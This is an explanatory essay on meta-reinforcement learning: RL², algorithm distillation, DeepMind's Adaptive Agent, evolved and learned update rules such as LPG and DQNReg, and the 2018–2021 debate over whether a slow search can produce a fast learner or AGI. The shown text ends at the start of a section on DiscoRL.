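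Here T is the total number of steps in all the rollouts on one task, hₜ is the hidden state, and the average E is over all the training tasks and all the ways each could play out. No fixed routine can score well if different tasks need different actions. Even without a special bonus for exploration, the agent gets the most reward if it uses its first rollout to find out which task it faces, because this raises its reward in all the later ones.

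The agent learns at two speeds. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the parameters change only after a whole group of rollouts, while the hidden state changes at every step. Duan and colleagues did not design the fast learning procedure. For the slow one, they used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

### A bandit problem, step by step

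A bandit is a game with several levers, or arms, like a row of slot machines. The agent pulls one arm at a time and tries to earn as much as possible from a limited number of pulls. It has to divide those pulls between finding out which arms pay well and pulling the best one it has found.

In the DeepMind paper *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network on bandit tasks that each had 11 arms and allowed only five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The target changes from task to task. Arm 11 never pays more than 1, but its payout reveals the target: 0.1 if the target is arm 1, 0.2 if it is arm 2, and so on.

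An agent that maximized only its next reward would avoid arm 11, which gives 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the first ten arms gives an average of 1.4. But an agent that starts with arm 11 can then pull the target four times, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that instead tries the first ten arms one by one, and stays with the target once it finds it, gets an average total of 11.

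An untrained network pulls arms more or less at random. Occasionally it pulls arm 11, receives 0.2, and then happens to pull arm 2 and earns 5. That rollout goes better than expected, so the policy gradient makes both choices more likely in the same circumstances. Pulling arm 2 without the clue from arm 11 also earns 5 now and then, but the target changes from task to task, so over many tasks no arm does better than the others unless the network chooses it based on the clue.

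After training, Wang and colleagues froze the network's parameters by setting the learning rate to zero, then gave it new tasks. The network starts each task with a blank memory and pulls arm 11. If arm 11 pays 0.7, the network's next input contains the arm it pulled and the 0.7 reward, which changes its hidden state. With this hidden state, the same parameters make arm 7 the most likely choice. Arm 7 pays 5, and the network pulls it three more times, for a total of 20.7. If arm 11 pays 0.3 on the next task, the same network then pulls arm 3.

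The hidden state holds what the agent has learned about the current task, and the parameters hold what all the tasks have in common, such as arm 11 giving a clue. This makes the learner fast but specialised. If the clue moved to arm 4, the network would presumably keep pulling arm 11. The standard bandit algorithms Thompson sampling and UCB could not use the clue.

### Nearly as good as the best hand-designed algorithms

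Duan and colleagues tested RL² on more ordinary bandits, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. They compared it with UCB, which favours arms it has tried less often, and with the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for a slightly different version of the problem. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits.

| Arms | Pulls | Random play | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
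|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the hand-designed algorithms on short problems but fell behind on the longest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy directly, and it performed as well as that strategy. The network could therefore run the better algorithm, but the outer loop, a slow RL algorithm, had failed to find it. Weaknesses in the slow algorithm limit how good a fast algorithm it can produce.

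In theory, the outer loop should produce the best possible learner for its training tasks. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if training fully succeeded, the network would imitate the Bayes-optimal policy, which chooses actions by weighing every possible task by its probability. That policy can be calculated directly only for the simplest problems.

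Training took a lot of data for such small games. Duan and colleagues used batches of 250,000 for up to 1,000 updates. If the batches count single pulls, the outer loop took up to 250 million pulls to produce a player about as good as existing formulas. Wang and colleagues needed far fewer for a simpler, two-armed bandit. They trained on 20,000 tasks of 100 pulls each, or two million pulls.

Both teams also tried harder problems. In small mazes, Duan and colleagues' agent took an average of 52 steps to find the target on its first attempt and 39 on its second, so it had remembered something. However, it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Wang and colleagues copied a famous experiment with monkeys, showing their agent two pictures it had never seen in training. Choosing one always brought a reward, and choosing the other a penalty. After a single choice, the trained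 agent always picked the rewarded picture. Only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the better of two network designs and its best settings.

### Algorithm distillation: imitating an agent as it improves

RL² has to discover a learning algorithm by trial and error. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, copied an existing one instead. They trained thousands of ordinary agents, each on its own task, and recorded every observation, action and reward from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilful ones. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next action in these histories. It learned to minimise this loss:

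L(θ) = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ₋₁ is now the record of earlier steps rather than a hidden state. The agents kept improving, so to predict their actions accurately, the transformer has to predict somewhat better behaviour than it has just seen. When it acts in a new task, its own attempts become the history, and each attempt tends to improve on the last even though the transformer's parameters stay fixed.

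The main test was a dark room of nine by nine squares, in which the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be in any of the 81 squares, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. After training on fewer than 2,000 of them, the transformer performed almost optimally on tasks that were mostly new to it. It needed a memory of two to four rollouts, because a shorter one contains too little improvement to imitate. A transformer trained only on the play of agents that had already mastered their tasks failed in most of the environments, because those agents knew where to go and their play contained no examples of searching.

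The copy also learned from less experience than the original. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 2,048 tasks for 2,000 rollouts each, or about 205 million steps in total. They kept only every tenth rollout, so the transformer's training data showed the agents improving over 200 rollouts instead of 2,000, and the transformer learned to improve at roughly this faster pace. The original algorithm still ended up slightly better when it had enough time. Algorithm distillation can therefore speed up a known way of learning, but its objective doesn't reward the transformer for finding a better one.

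### The Adaptive Agent: 25 billion tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, returned to the RL² approach on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Each task has its own laws. For example, when a yellow sphere comes close to a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. Some of these laws can be hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment. In one test, the agent must hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. It can create one by bringing the right two objects together, but if it combines the wrong pair, they disappear and the task becomes unsolvable.

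Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA had up to six attempts at each task during training. As in RL², it kept its memory between attempts. That memory was a transformer that could look back over about 1,800 steps. The team found that a plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The team therefore trained the agent only on a changing list of 1,000 tasks. These were tasks on which the agent still predicted its future reward poorly in its final attempt. This worked better than choosing tasks at random, and the chosen tasks gradually became more complex. The team also trained a smaller network first, which guided the large one through its first four billion steps.

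Training used a pool of 25 billion tasks. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, and the smaller network for another 25 billion. Even if each step is only one video frame, AdA's steps alone add up to more than a century of play. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU devices, and AdA was still improving when the team stopped.

After training, AdA improved with repeated attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand to compare AdA with 100 people, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Over up to eight attempts at a task, or about five minutes at most, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's. AdA also had higher absolute scores, although some players complained of a slow connection. People still did better in a few cases. AdA could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which very rarely happens in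 XLand.

AdA learns new tasks as fast as humans do only in XLand, the world where it trained. If an ordinary agent needed ten million steps for each new task, learning about 12,500 tasks would take it as many steps as AdA's training did, 125 billion. XLand can generate far more tasks than that, at least 10⁴⁰. But AdA's faster learning has practical value only if it carries over to tasks that people want solved.

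### Evolving a loss function

In all these systems, the learning algorithm is inseparable from the network that acts. Other researchers looked for an update rule that could train new agents from scratch.

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), from OpenAI, Berkeley and MIT, replaced the policy-gradient formula with a small neural network that computes a number called the loss. Its inputs are up to 1,024 of the agent's latest steps and the agent's action probabilities. The agent starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. The search space is therefore every function that the loss network can represent.

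The outer loop has to find parameters φ for the loss network that make agents successful by the end of their training. There is no formula connecting φ with an agent's final return, so the researchers used evolution strategies, a method that only needs to try things out. In each round, it makes 64 random variations of φ, trains four new agents with each, and moves φ towards the variations that worked best:

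φ ← φ + δ × (1 / 64σ) × Σ Fᵥ εᵥ

Here εᵥ is the v-th random variation, σ sets the size of the variations, Fᵥ is the average final return of the four agents, and δ is the step size. The method ran for 5,000 rounds and trained 1.28 million agents. On the task with a one-legged hopping robot, each agent trained for 8,192 steps, for a total of about 10.5 billion.

The training tasks varied the simulated robots' bodies, gravity and friction, or the places they had to reach. New agents learned faster with the evolved loss than with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, though PPO works poorly with batches as small as those in the experiment. On several tasks they did so without a reward signal. The loss network detected progress from the robot's movements, which helps only if new tasks reward the same kind of movement.

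To test transfer, the researchers trained the loss on a four-legged robot whose targets were always to its right, and then put the targets on its left. New agents using the evolved loss learned to walk left. An RL² agent kept walking right, only more slowly. RL² had been much faster with targets on the right, because it hardly had to learn anything. Agents using the evolved loss started from a random policy each time, so they needed thousands of steps but could learn something new.

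### Learning what to predict

The policy gradient is only part of a modern RL algorithm. Most algorithms also predict future rewards, and people chose what these predictions should be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) left this choice to the outer loop as well. Its update rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

Besides its action probabilities, an LPG agent puts out a list y of 30 numbers for each state. Nobody assigns them a meaning. The update rule is a recurrent network that reads the agent's last 20 steps backwards, so that its output for each step can take later events into account. It produces two targets, π̂ and ŷ, and the agent's parameters change in this direction:

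∇ log π(a | s) × π̂ − α ∇ D(y(s), ŷ)

The first term is the policy gradient from before, with π̂ in place of R − b. The second moves the agent's 30 numbers towards ŷ. D measures how far apart the two lists are, and α sets the weight of this term. The rule receives the reward, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, the 30 numbers for the current and next states, and whether the rollout has ended. It doesn't receive the observation or which action was chosen, so the same rule can train an agent in a grid or on a television screen.

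The outer loop calculates how a small change in the rule would have altered the agent's successive updates, and therefore its return, then changes the rule to increase the return. This is more direct than varying the rule at random, but the computer has to keep the whole chain of updates in memory, as *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) points out. Oh and colleagues could therefore calculate the effect of a change over only a few updates, rather than over an agent's whole training.

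LPG was trained on three kinds of toy environments, with five versions of each: grids with objects in fixed places, grids with objects in random places, and chains of states in which the first action determines a reward at the end. On most of them, LPG beat a standard hand-designed algorithm called A2C. The outer loop that found LPG was a policy-gradient method, so an ordinary RL algorithm had produced a rule that learned better than that algorithm did, at least on the tasks used to find the rule.

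The 30 numbers behaved like value estimates. Some were high near rewarding squares, and the high values spread to neighbouring squares, much as in DQN. When Oh and colleagues supplied an ordinary value function and let the outer loop learn only π̂, the results were much worse. LPG had therefore learned its own form of value estimation, an idea researchers had developed over decades, and its version worked better with the rest of the rule.

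The transfer test moved LPG from these toy environments to Atari games, which are much more complex. LPG was competitive with hand-designed algorithms on a number of the games, although none of them had been used in the search. Someone still had to set the learning rate and similar hyperparameters by hand for the new environments.

### Rules that people can read

LPG's rule is a network, so it is hard to tell why it works. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes and colleagues searched for loss functions written as short formulas. Each candidate is a graph of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the largest in a list. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020), which extends this kind of search, describes the graph's inputs as states, actions, rewards, network parameters and constants, and its output as the loss.

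The outer loop keeps a population of formulas, randomly changes the good ones, and trains new agents to test the changed formulas. When the population is full, the loop removes the oldest formula rather than the worst. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this prevents a formula from surviving on one lucky result, because it must do well again to stay.

Co-Reyes and colleagues ran the search on simple control problems and grid worlds. When it started from nothing, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the principle behind DQN. The method adjusts the value of an action to reduce the error δ:

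δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Starting from DQN, whose loss is δ², the search found DQNReg, whose loss is δ² + 0.1 × Q(s, a). The added term favours lower values. If the usual target for an action is 5, the loss is smallest at 4.95. This is a sensible correction because DQN takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates and so tends to overestimate. DQNReg scored 3.907 in the search, while δ² alone scored 2.28 and ranked 13,246th. The three formulas ranked just below DQNReg were small variations on the same idea. In the transfer test, DQNReg also did well on other control problems and grids, and on some Atari games, although the search had never used images.

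*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) searched a narrower space in which every rule comes with a guarantee. *Mirror Learning* (2022) had shown that many policy-gradient methods maximise the expected gain from a new policy minus a penalty for moving away from the old one, called the drift. If the drift meets a few conditions, each update improves the policy, at least in theory. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) lists the conditions: the drift is never negative, is zero when the policy stays the same, and has a slope of zero there. It also gives the drift for PPO:

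drift = max(0, [ρ − clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] × A)

Here ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A is how much better the action was than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, raising the action's probability by 20% brings a gain of 1.2 and no penalty. Raising it by 30% brings a gain of 1.3 and a penalty of 0.1, which still nets 1.2, so there is no reason to go beyond 20%.

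The 2022 search replaced this formula with a small network that always satisfies the conditions. It used evolution, as *Evolved Policy Gradients* had, and judged each network by the final return of the agents it trained. The tasks came from Brax, a robot simulator that runs thousands of rollouts in parallel, so the researchers could train hundreds of agents per minute. They then studied the best drift network and wrote a short formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation, that captured its main features. Both the network and the formula beat PPO in Brax and transferred to settings outside the search.

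### Limits of the tasks and the search

These systems learned the regularities of their training tasks, including accidental ones. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two-armed bandits in which the two arms' chances of reward always added up to 1. They did very well on new bandits of this type, but worse than other networks when the arms were independent. Laskin and colleagues put the best arm among the odd-numbered arms in 95% of training bandits, and among the even-numbered arms in 95% of test bandits. RL² failed to adapt, but algorithm distillation did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied, probably because that algorithm did not favor odd-numbered arms.

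Training on more varied tasks helps agents learn new ones. In the room with the key and door, algorithm distillation did not learn on new tasks after training on 18 or fewer, learned a little after training on 37, and did best after training on more than 1,200. Even AdA did better with 25 billion training tasks than with 200 million, and a larger network benefited more from the increase.

How long a learned algorithm keeps working can also depend on how long its training lasted. The evolved loss for the hopping robot worked for the 128 updates used in the search, but when agents trained for longer, their performance declined and then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by starting each agent in the search from a randomly chosen policy trained in an earlier round. AdA stopped improving after about 13 attempts at a task. After training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept improving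 for more than half an hour.

The obvious remedy is to train for longer on larger and more varied tasks, but this takes a lot of computation because every test of an update rule requires training at least one agent with it. Researchers therefore used toy grids, short robot tasks or very fast simulators. They also restricted the search to make it manageable. The drift function, for example, can change how cautiously an agent updates its policy but can't introduce a new kind of prediction. The search for LPG was less restricted, but Oh and colleagues found its training unstable without several additional constraints. A wide search over demanding environments needed far more computation, and DeepMind attempted one with DiscoRL, a rule it published in 2025.

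## 2018 to 2021: the argument over whether a slow learner can build a fast one

The learned algorithms of these years were expensive. The search for the hopping robot's loss function took about 10.5 billion steps, while each new agent that used the result trained for only 8,192. Some researchers still expected the approach to pay off, because a cruder search had once done something similar: natural selection had produced the human brain. Their argument runs roughly like this:

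1. Evolution is a slow and wasteful search. Each life adds little information beyond how many offspring survived.
2. Evolution nevertheless produced animals that learn quickly, including people.
3. An RL outer loop is a search of broadly the same kind, and it can use more of the information in each trial.
4. Therefore, with enough computation and suitable tasks, an inefficient RL algorithm could produce a learner far more efficient than itself.

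Evolution's example suggests that a slow learner can build a fast one, but not how much time or how many resources this requires. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. It is also a single success, and anyone who considers it must live somewhere the search succeeded, so it doesn't tell us how often such searches succeed.

### What a slow search is good for

Gwern Branwen explored the idea in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay first published in 2018. One example is a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its staff make perhaps a billion decisions over many years and receive one bit of information about all of them. If the company fails, nobody can tell whether the accountant, the research budget or a distant war was to blame. Across thousands of companies, though, good decisions will be somewhat more common among the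 survivors. Evolution works the same way. It needs a huge number of trials, but nobody has to understand why any of them failed.

Methods that use information from within each trial need fewer trials. According to Gwern, policy-gradient methods learned Atari games with 3 to 10 times less data than an evolutionary method that compared only final scores. PILCO, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and traces the reward back through it, can learn to balance a pole on a cart in as few as 10 rollouts, while standard policy gradients can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it can't handle problems much harder than the pole. An outer loop based on RL should therefore need less data than evolution did, although the most data-efficient methods may need too much computation to be practical.

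The slow outer loop also has an advantage over the fast learner inside it, because it measures the result that matters. A fast learner needs frequent feedback, which can reward the wrong behavior. DeepMind ran into this problem when it trained teams to play capture the flag in a video game. Learning only from wins and losses was too slow, but an agent that learned from points could collect plenty of them and still lose the match. DeepMind let 30 agents learn by RL from their own internal rewards, while an outer loop compared how often they won. The outer loop corrected misleading internal rewards by replacing weaker agents with altered copies of better ones, and the alterations included how much reward each event in the game was worth.

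### Fast learning depends on slow learning

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, argued more generally that fast learning always depends on slower learning that came before it. They gave two reasons why the first deep RL agents learned so slowly. The agents started with the weak prior described earlier, and each update had to be small because a large change to a network's parameters can overwrite what it has already learned.

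An agent can avoid the wait for small updates by keeping a record of past events. In episodic RL, the agent stores each situation with the rewards that followed. It compares a new situation with the stored ones and averages their rewards, giving more weight to the most similar. A single discovery can then change its next decision. But this only works if the agent can tell which situations are alike in ways that matter, which its network has to learn through the usual small updates.

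The networks that learned to solve bandit problems within their own memory, which the same researchers had helped to develop, address the weak prior. Their outer loop is also slow, but the inner algorithm can outperform the outer one on the tasks it was trained for, because it already has the right assumptions about them. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that people similarly learn at several speeds. Evolution shapes the brain's structure and learning rules, which speed up learning over a lifetime, and what a person learns over the years supplies assumptions for learning within seconds.

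Some evidence supports the faster end of this chain. One theory holds that dopamine slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex until activity there carries out a faster learning procedure of its own. When researchers trained a recurrent network on a foraging task that monkeys had performed, its units came to respond to the last action, the last reward and the value of the current option, much as the monkeys' neurons did. This similarity doesn't prove that the monkeys' brains acquired the procedure in the same way. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* reports human behaviour that also fits learning at two speeds, but the experiment couldn't show whether the fast part happens in neural activity and the slow part in the connections.

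Botvinick and colleagues point out that evolution favours learners that exploit the regularities of the environments in which brains evolved, rather than truly general-purpose learners. The human example therefore supports the claim that a slow search can find a fast learner for a particular kind of environment, but it gives less reason to expect one that learns quickly in any environment.

### Automating the whole search

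Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed to imitate evolution much more fully. An AI-generating algorithm would start with almost nothing and eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. It would search for network structures, learning algorithms, and the environments in which agents learn. Clune expected this to work partly because of the history of computer vision. Researchers first programmed vision systems by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a machine learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks that learned everything from data replaced both approaches. Clune expected learned algorithms to replace hand-designed ones in the same way, and thought this route more likely than not to reach AGI before hand design did, though with high uncertainty.

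The outer loop could use policy gradients instead of evolution, as RL² did, and it could work on known weaknesses of learning algorithms. Neural networks, for example, tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Clune and others used an outer loop to train a network in which some neurons control how much other parts can learn. The trained network could learn 600 tasks in sequence while keeping most of its earlier skills.

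Clune considered the search for environments the hardest part. Self-play has produced superhuman Go players, but playing Go won't teach an agent to drive or write poetry. An outer loop that creates new environments needs a way to tell which are useful, and a direct test of intelligence would help little. Clune borrowed an example from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the highest IQ scores. Every bacterium scores zero, so the test gives no basis for selection. A measure can also lead the search in the wrong direction. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar.

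In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed a related idea about single agents, that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The program AlphaZero similarly received a reward only for winning or losing at Go, and it learned openings, tactics and the balance of attack and defence as parts of one skill.

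*Reward is enough* leaves open how such an agent would learn. It allows for "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms" and gives no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency. It also describes knowledge that an agent can't acquire from its own rewards. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn what a lion is. Something has to supply that knowledge in advance, and in nature the outer loop did.

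### How many tasks it takes to recover the cost

A short formula gives the break-even point for an outer loop. Suppose the outer loop takes C environment steps, the old algorithm needs a steps for each task, and the new algorithm needs b. Over n later tasks, the search saves experience if:

C + n × b < n × a, or equivalently n × (a − b) > C

An outer loop saves steps overall only if the number of later tasks times the steps saved on each exceeds the number of steps in the outer loop. For example, suppose an outer loop of 10 billion steps finds an algorithm that needs 50 million steps per task instead of 200 million. The algorithm saves 150 million steps per task, so the total saved exceeds 10 billion after 67 tasks. Even an algorithm that needed no experience would save only 200 million steps per task and would take 50 tasks to save 10 billion.

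If the new algorithm helps with only a fifth of tasks, and the rest take as long as before, the average saving falls to 30 million steps per task, and it takes 334 tasks to save more steps than the search used. This assumes that people know in advance which tasks will benefit. If they spend 20 million steps on each of the other tasks before going back to the old algorithm, the average saving falls to 14 million steps, and it takes 715 tasks. If they waste 37.5 million steps on each, the average saving is zero, and the steps used in the search are never recovered.

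The calculation also gives every step equal weight. If the outer loop runs in a simulator where a step takes a thousandth of the resources of a step on a real robot, its 10 billion steps are equivalent to 10 million real ones. The algorithm would then save more than that on its first robot task, provided it still works outside the simulator.

A second search can save fewer steps per task. If it takes another 10 billion steps and makes learning four times faster again, each task takes 12.5 million steps instead of 50 million, a saving of 37.5 million, and the search breaks even after 267 tasks. A third, equally successful search would need 1,067. But an outer loop uses most of its steps to train agents that test its candidates. If those agents also learn four times faster, the second search takes only 2.5 billion steps and again breaks even after 67 tasks. Repeated improvement therefore stays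 worthwhile much longer if each new algorithm also shortens the search for the next one.

For an inefficient learner to make up for its inefficiency by producing better ones, five conditions have to hold:

1. The space that the outer loop searches contains a better learner.
2. The outer loop can measure how good a learner is at an affordable cost.
3. The learner still works on tasks outside the search.
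4. People use it on enough tasks to recover the cost of finding it.
5. Further rounds of the search keep producing improvements worth their cost.

Evolution is weak evidence for several of these. It shows that good learners exist and that a blind search can find one, but the learners it produced never had to save as many resources as the search used. Learned Policy Gradient, the rule discovered in toy environments that was competitive on a number of Atari games, is more direct evidence for the first three, at least on a small scale. None of the experiments described so far used a discovered algorithm to search for the next one.

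### Byrnes: the outer loop gets too little information

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) argued that people are unlikely to create AGI by having an automated search do most of the design work. In that scenario, the search produces a learner that its programmers don't understand and that works without further help from the search. Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code for a learning algorithm, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. Engineers write the code, so they take the place of evolution.

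The main objection is that the search would take too long. Children take years to develop a common-sense understanding of the world, and Byrnes guesses that an early machine of this kind would need at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year, for a single trial from scratch. If each trial takes a month and shows only whether the new version is better than the old one, the outer loop gets at most 12 bits of information a year. A company that tested 1,000 versions at once and kept the best would get up to about 10 bits per round, or 120 bits a year. This might be enough to tune the settings of a human-designed algorithm, but Byrnes doubts that it is enough to invent one. Programmers would also be unlikely to wait years while the search made one small change after another. They would look at what went wrong and rewrite the code themselves.

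Byrnes also asks why it makes sense for a machine to learn to recognise images but not to learn how to learn. Automated design works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier fits this description, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second and it has to capture many details about what trucks look like. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the algorithm's principles are often simple, such as the assumption that things seen before are likely to turn up again.

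A good learner found by search might still run slowly. Programmers who know that a program has to sort a list can use the fastest method for their hardware. A neural network that learned to sort would have to do it with matrix multiplications. Byrnes expects this to make a learner inside a network slower than a hand-written one, possibly by orders of magnitude. A commenter expected the slowdown to be much less than tenfold for almost any useful algorithm, if engineers choose a network that suits their hardware.

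### The replies to Byrnes

Gwern objected in the comments on Byrnes's essay that it left out Clune's arguments and a line of research on evolving learning algorithms. That research included a search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Gwern also cited the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that can make use of more computation tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

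Byrnes replied that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of the final algorithm. People had written the rest, probably thousands of lines of code, and had deliberately chosen a search space that included temporal-difference learning. He added that every success Sutton mentions in "The Bitter Lesson" is a learning algorithm written by people. Byrnes said he was not dismissing such searches, and allowed that a few more of them might be enough to reach AGI, though this seemed doubtful.

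Byrnes is right that this search left most of the design to people. But how much information an outer loop gets depends on how long each trial takes. In Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits, a trial lasted only 100 pulls, and the outer loop shaped the network's entire way of learning from them. The search for Learned Policy Gradient got a direction in which to change each parameter, not just whether the result was better or worse, although it looked only a few of the agent's updates ahead. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest for a learner that takes months to evaluate, and general intelligence probably requires that kind of learner.

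An outer loop might not have to start every trial from nothing, because engineers could copy what one version has learned into the next. Evolution can't do this, since the genome is far too small to hold an adult's knowledge. Byrnes thinks copying would work only if people first designed a separate place to store the knowledge. If the same network held both the learning procedure and facts about the world, it would be hard to tell which parameters held which.

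Another problem arises when the outer loop has to produce both knowledge and the ability to learn. If it trains a network to read a biology textbook and answer questions, the network can learn to read well or it can learn the biology in advance, and every fact it already knows reduces the pressure to learn from the book. One remedy is to change the facts from task to task. RL² did this with bandits, and the Adaptive Agent later did it with invented laws of nature. A network can't know in advance which arm of a new bandit gives the highest reward. Changing the facts is harder in biology, where they are the same in every task.

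The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the same discussion that something similar had already happened by accident. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, using a procedure its programmers hadn't written. Byrnes found this impressive, but doubted that a network with fixed parameters could keep building new ideas on top of earlier ones, as a student of linear algebra does. Shah suggested that it could keep notes in an external memory. Much of their disagreement was about whether an AI as capable as a person could work efficiently without changing its parameters after training.

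Another commenter thought the slow progress of meta-learning was a reason to raise the estimate of how much computation a fully automated search would need, but not to rule out such a search. The commenter's revised guess was closer to 10³³ operations than to 10²⁸. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about three years for the lower figure and more than 300,000 years for the higher one. Both figures are guesses about future AI methods rather than estimates of what evolution used, which Clune describes only as "unfathomable amounts of computation". Evolution's total would be a poor guide to how much computation engineers would need, because they can choose the tasks, copy good designs exactly and stop unpromising trials early.

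### Alexander: can reward teach an agent to design agents?

Samuel Allen Alexander, a researcher at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, replied to Silver and colleagues in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, which takes up a question their paper had left out. If people can design RL agents, an AGI should be able to as well, and Alexander asks whether any environment could reward an agent for designing them. Showing that RL can master one more ability would not settle the matter, because if an RL agent can learn chess, it should also be possible to train an agent to design agents that learn chess, then one that designs those designers, and so on without end.

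Alexander also rejects the appeal to evolution, because natural selection has no reward signal and survival is hard to translate into one. A mutation might make animals more fertile but less tolerant of heat. Its carriers could thrive for generations until a single heat wave killed them all, so a reward based on number of offspring would have favored the wrong animals. This is a good objection to treating evolution as an example of RL. It is a weaker objection to the bootstrapping argument, which requires only that evolution was a slow search that found a fast learner. The outer loop could use evolution strategies, as it did for the hopping robot.

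The paper then describes an environment that might achieve this. The agent must write the code for a new agent using exactly k keystrokes, with k changing at random each time. It must also prove that its code is an agent and will never get stuck in an endless loop, since no general test can check this. A function f scores how good the new agent is, and that score is the reward. Fixing the number of keystrokes removes the incentive to submit the same tiny program over and over. If a ten-keystroke program scored 1, every better program took at least 100 keystrokes, and nothing scored above 2, an agent free to choose the length would earn the most reward by typing the same ten keystrokes forever.

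In Alexander's illustration, the agent types gibberish and receives −1 many times before it happens to write valid code for an agent that always takes the same action. This is a much worse form of the exploration problem from the chain of 20 choices. If the only valid answer took 20 keystrokes on a 30-key keyboard, random typing would need about 3.5 × 10²⁹ attempts on average to produce it. An agent that could already write code would have a far better starting point.

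Deciding what f should measure is harder. An agent may do well in some environments and badly in others, so f has to combine its results. The best-known theoretical measure, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, covers every environment that a computer could run, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Alexander suggests trying computable approximations and says that agents better than their designers might mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but doubts that the experiment would succeed so dramatically.

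Researchers who search for learning algorithms test them on a sample of tasks instead of trying to measure general ability directly. For Learned Policy Gradient, the measure was in effect the return that agents earned in 15 toy environments. This kept the computation manageable, but the outer loop favored features that would help elsewhere only if they also helped in the toy environments. A larger and more demanding sample would be a better guide to general ability, but testing each candidate would take more computation.

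## 2025: a machine-discovered learning rule beats hand-designed ones

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) came from a search in toy environments, and it matched hand-designed algorithms on only some Atari games. In October 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included several of LPG's designers published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) in *Nature*. They ran a much larger search on the Atari games themselves, and the resulting rule beat the published hand-designed rules they compared it with. They call the method DiscoRL, and its two main rules, Disco57 and Disco103, are named after the number of environments in each search.

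### The agent's five outputs

A DiscoRL agent takes in the current state s and puts out five things:

- π(s), the policy, which gives a probability for each action
- q(s, a), the return it expects after each action
- p(s, a), a prediction of what its policy will be after each action
- y(s), a list of numbers for the state
- z(s, a), a separate list of numbers for each action

On the centre square of the column game, where the agent can move up or down, it would output one list y and two lists z, one for each move.

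Researchers chose the meanings of π, q and p, but left the meanings of y and z to the outer loop. In LPG, y came to represent a kind of value estimate. A DiscoRL agent already has value estimates in q, so the outer loop can use y and z to predict something else. Because z has a separate list for each action, it can describe what each action leads to more easily than y, which has a single list for the whole state.

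### A network that sets the targets

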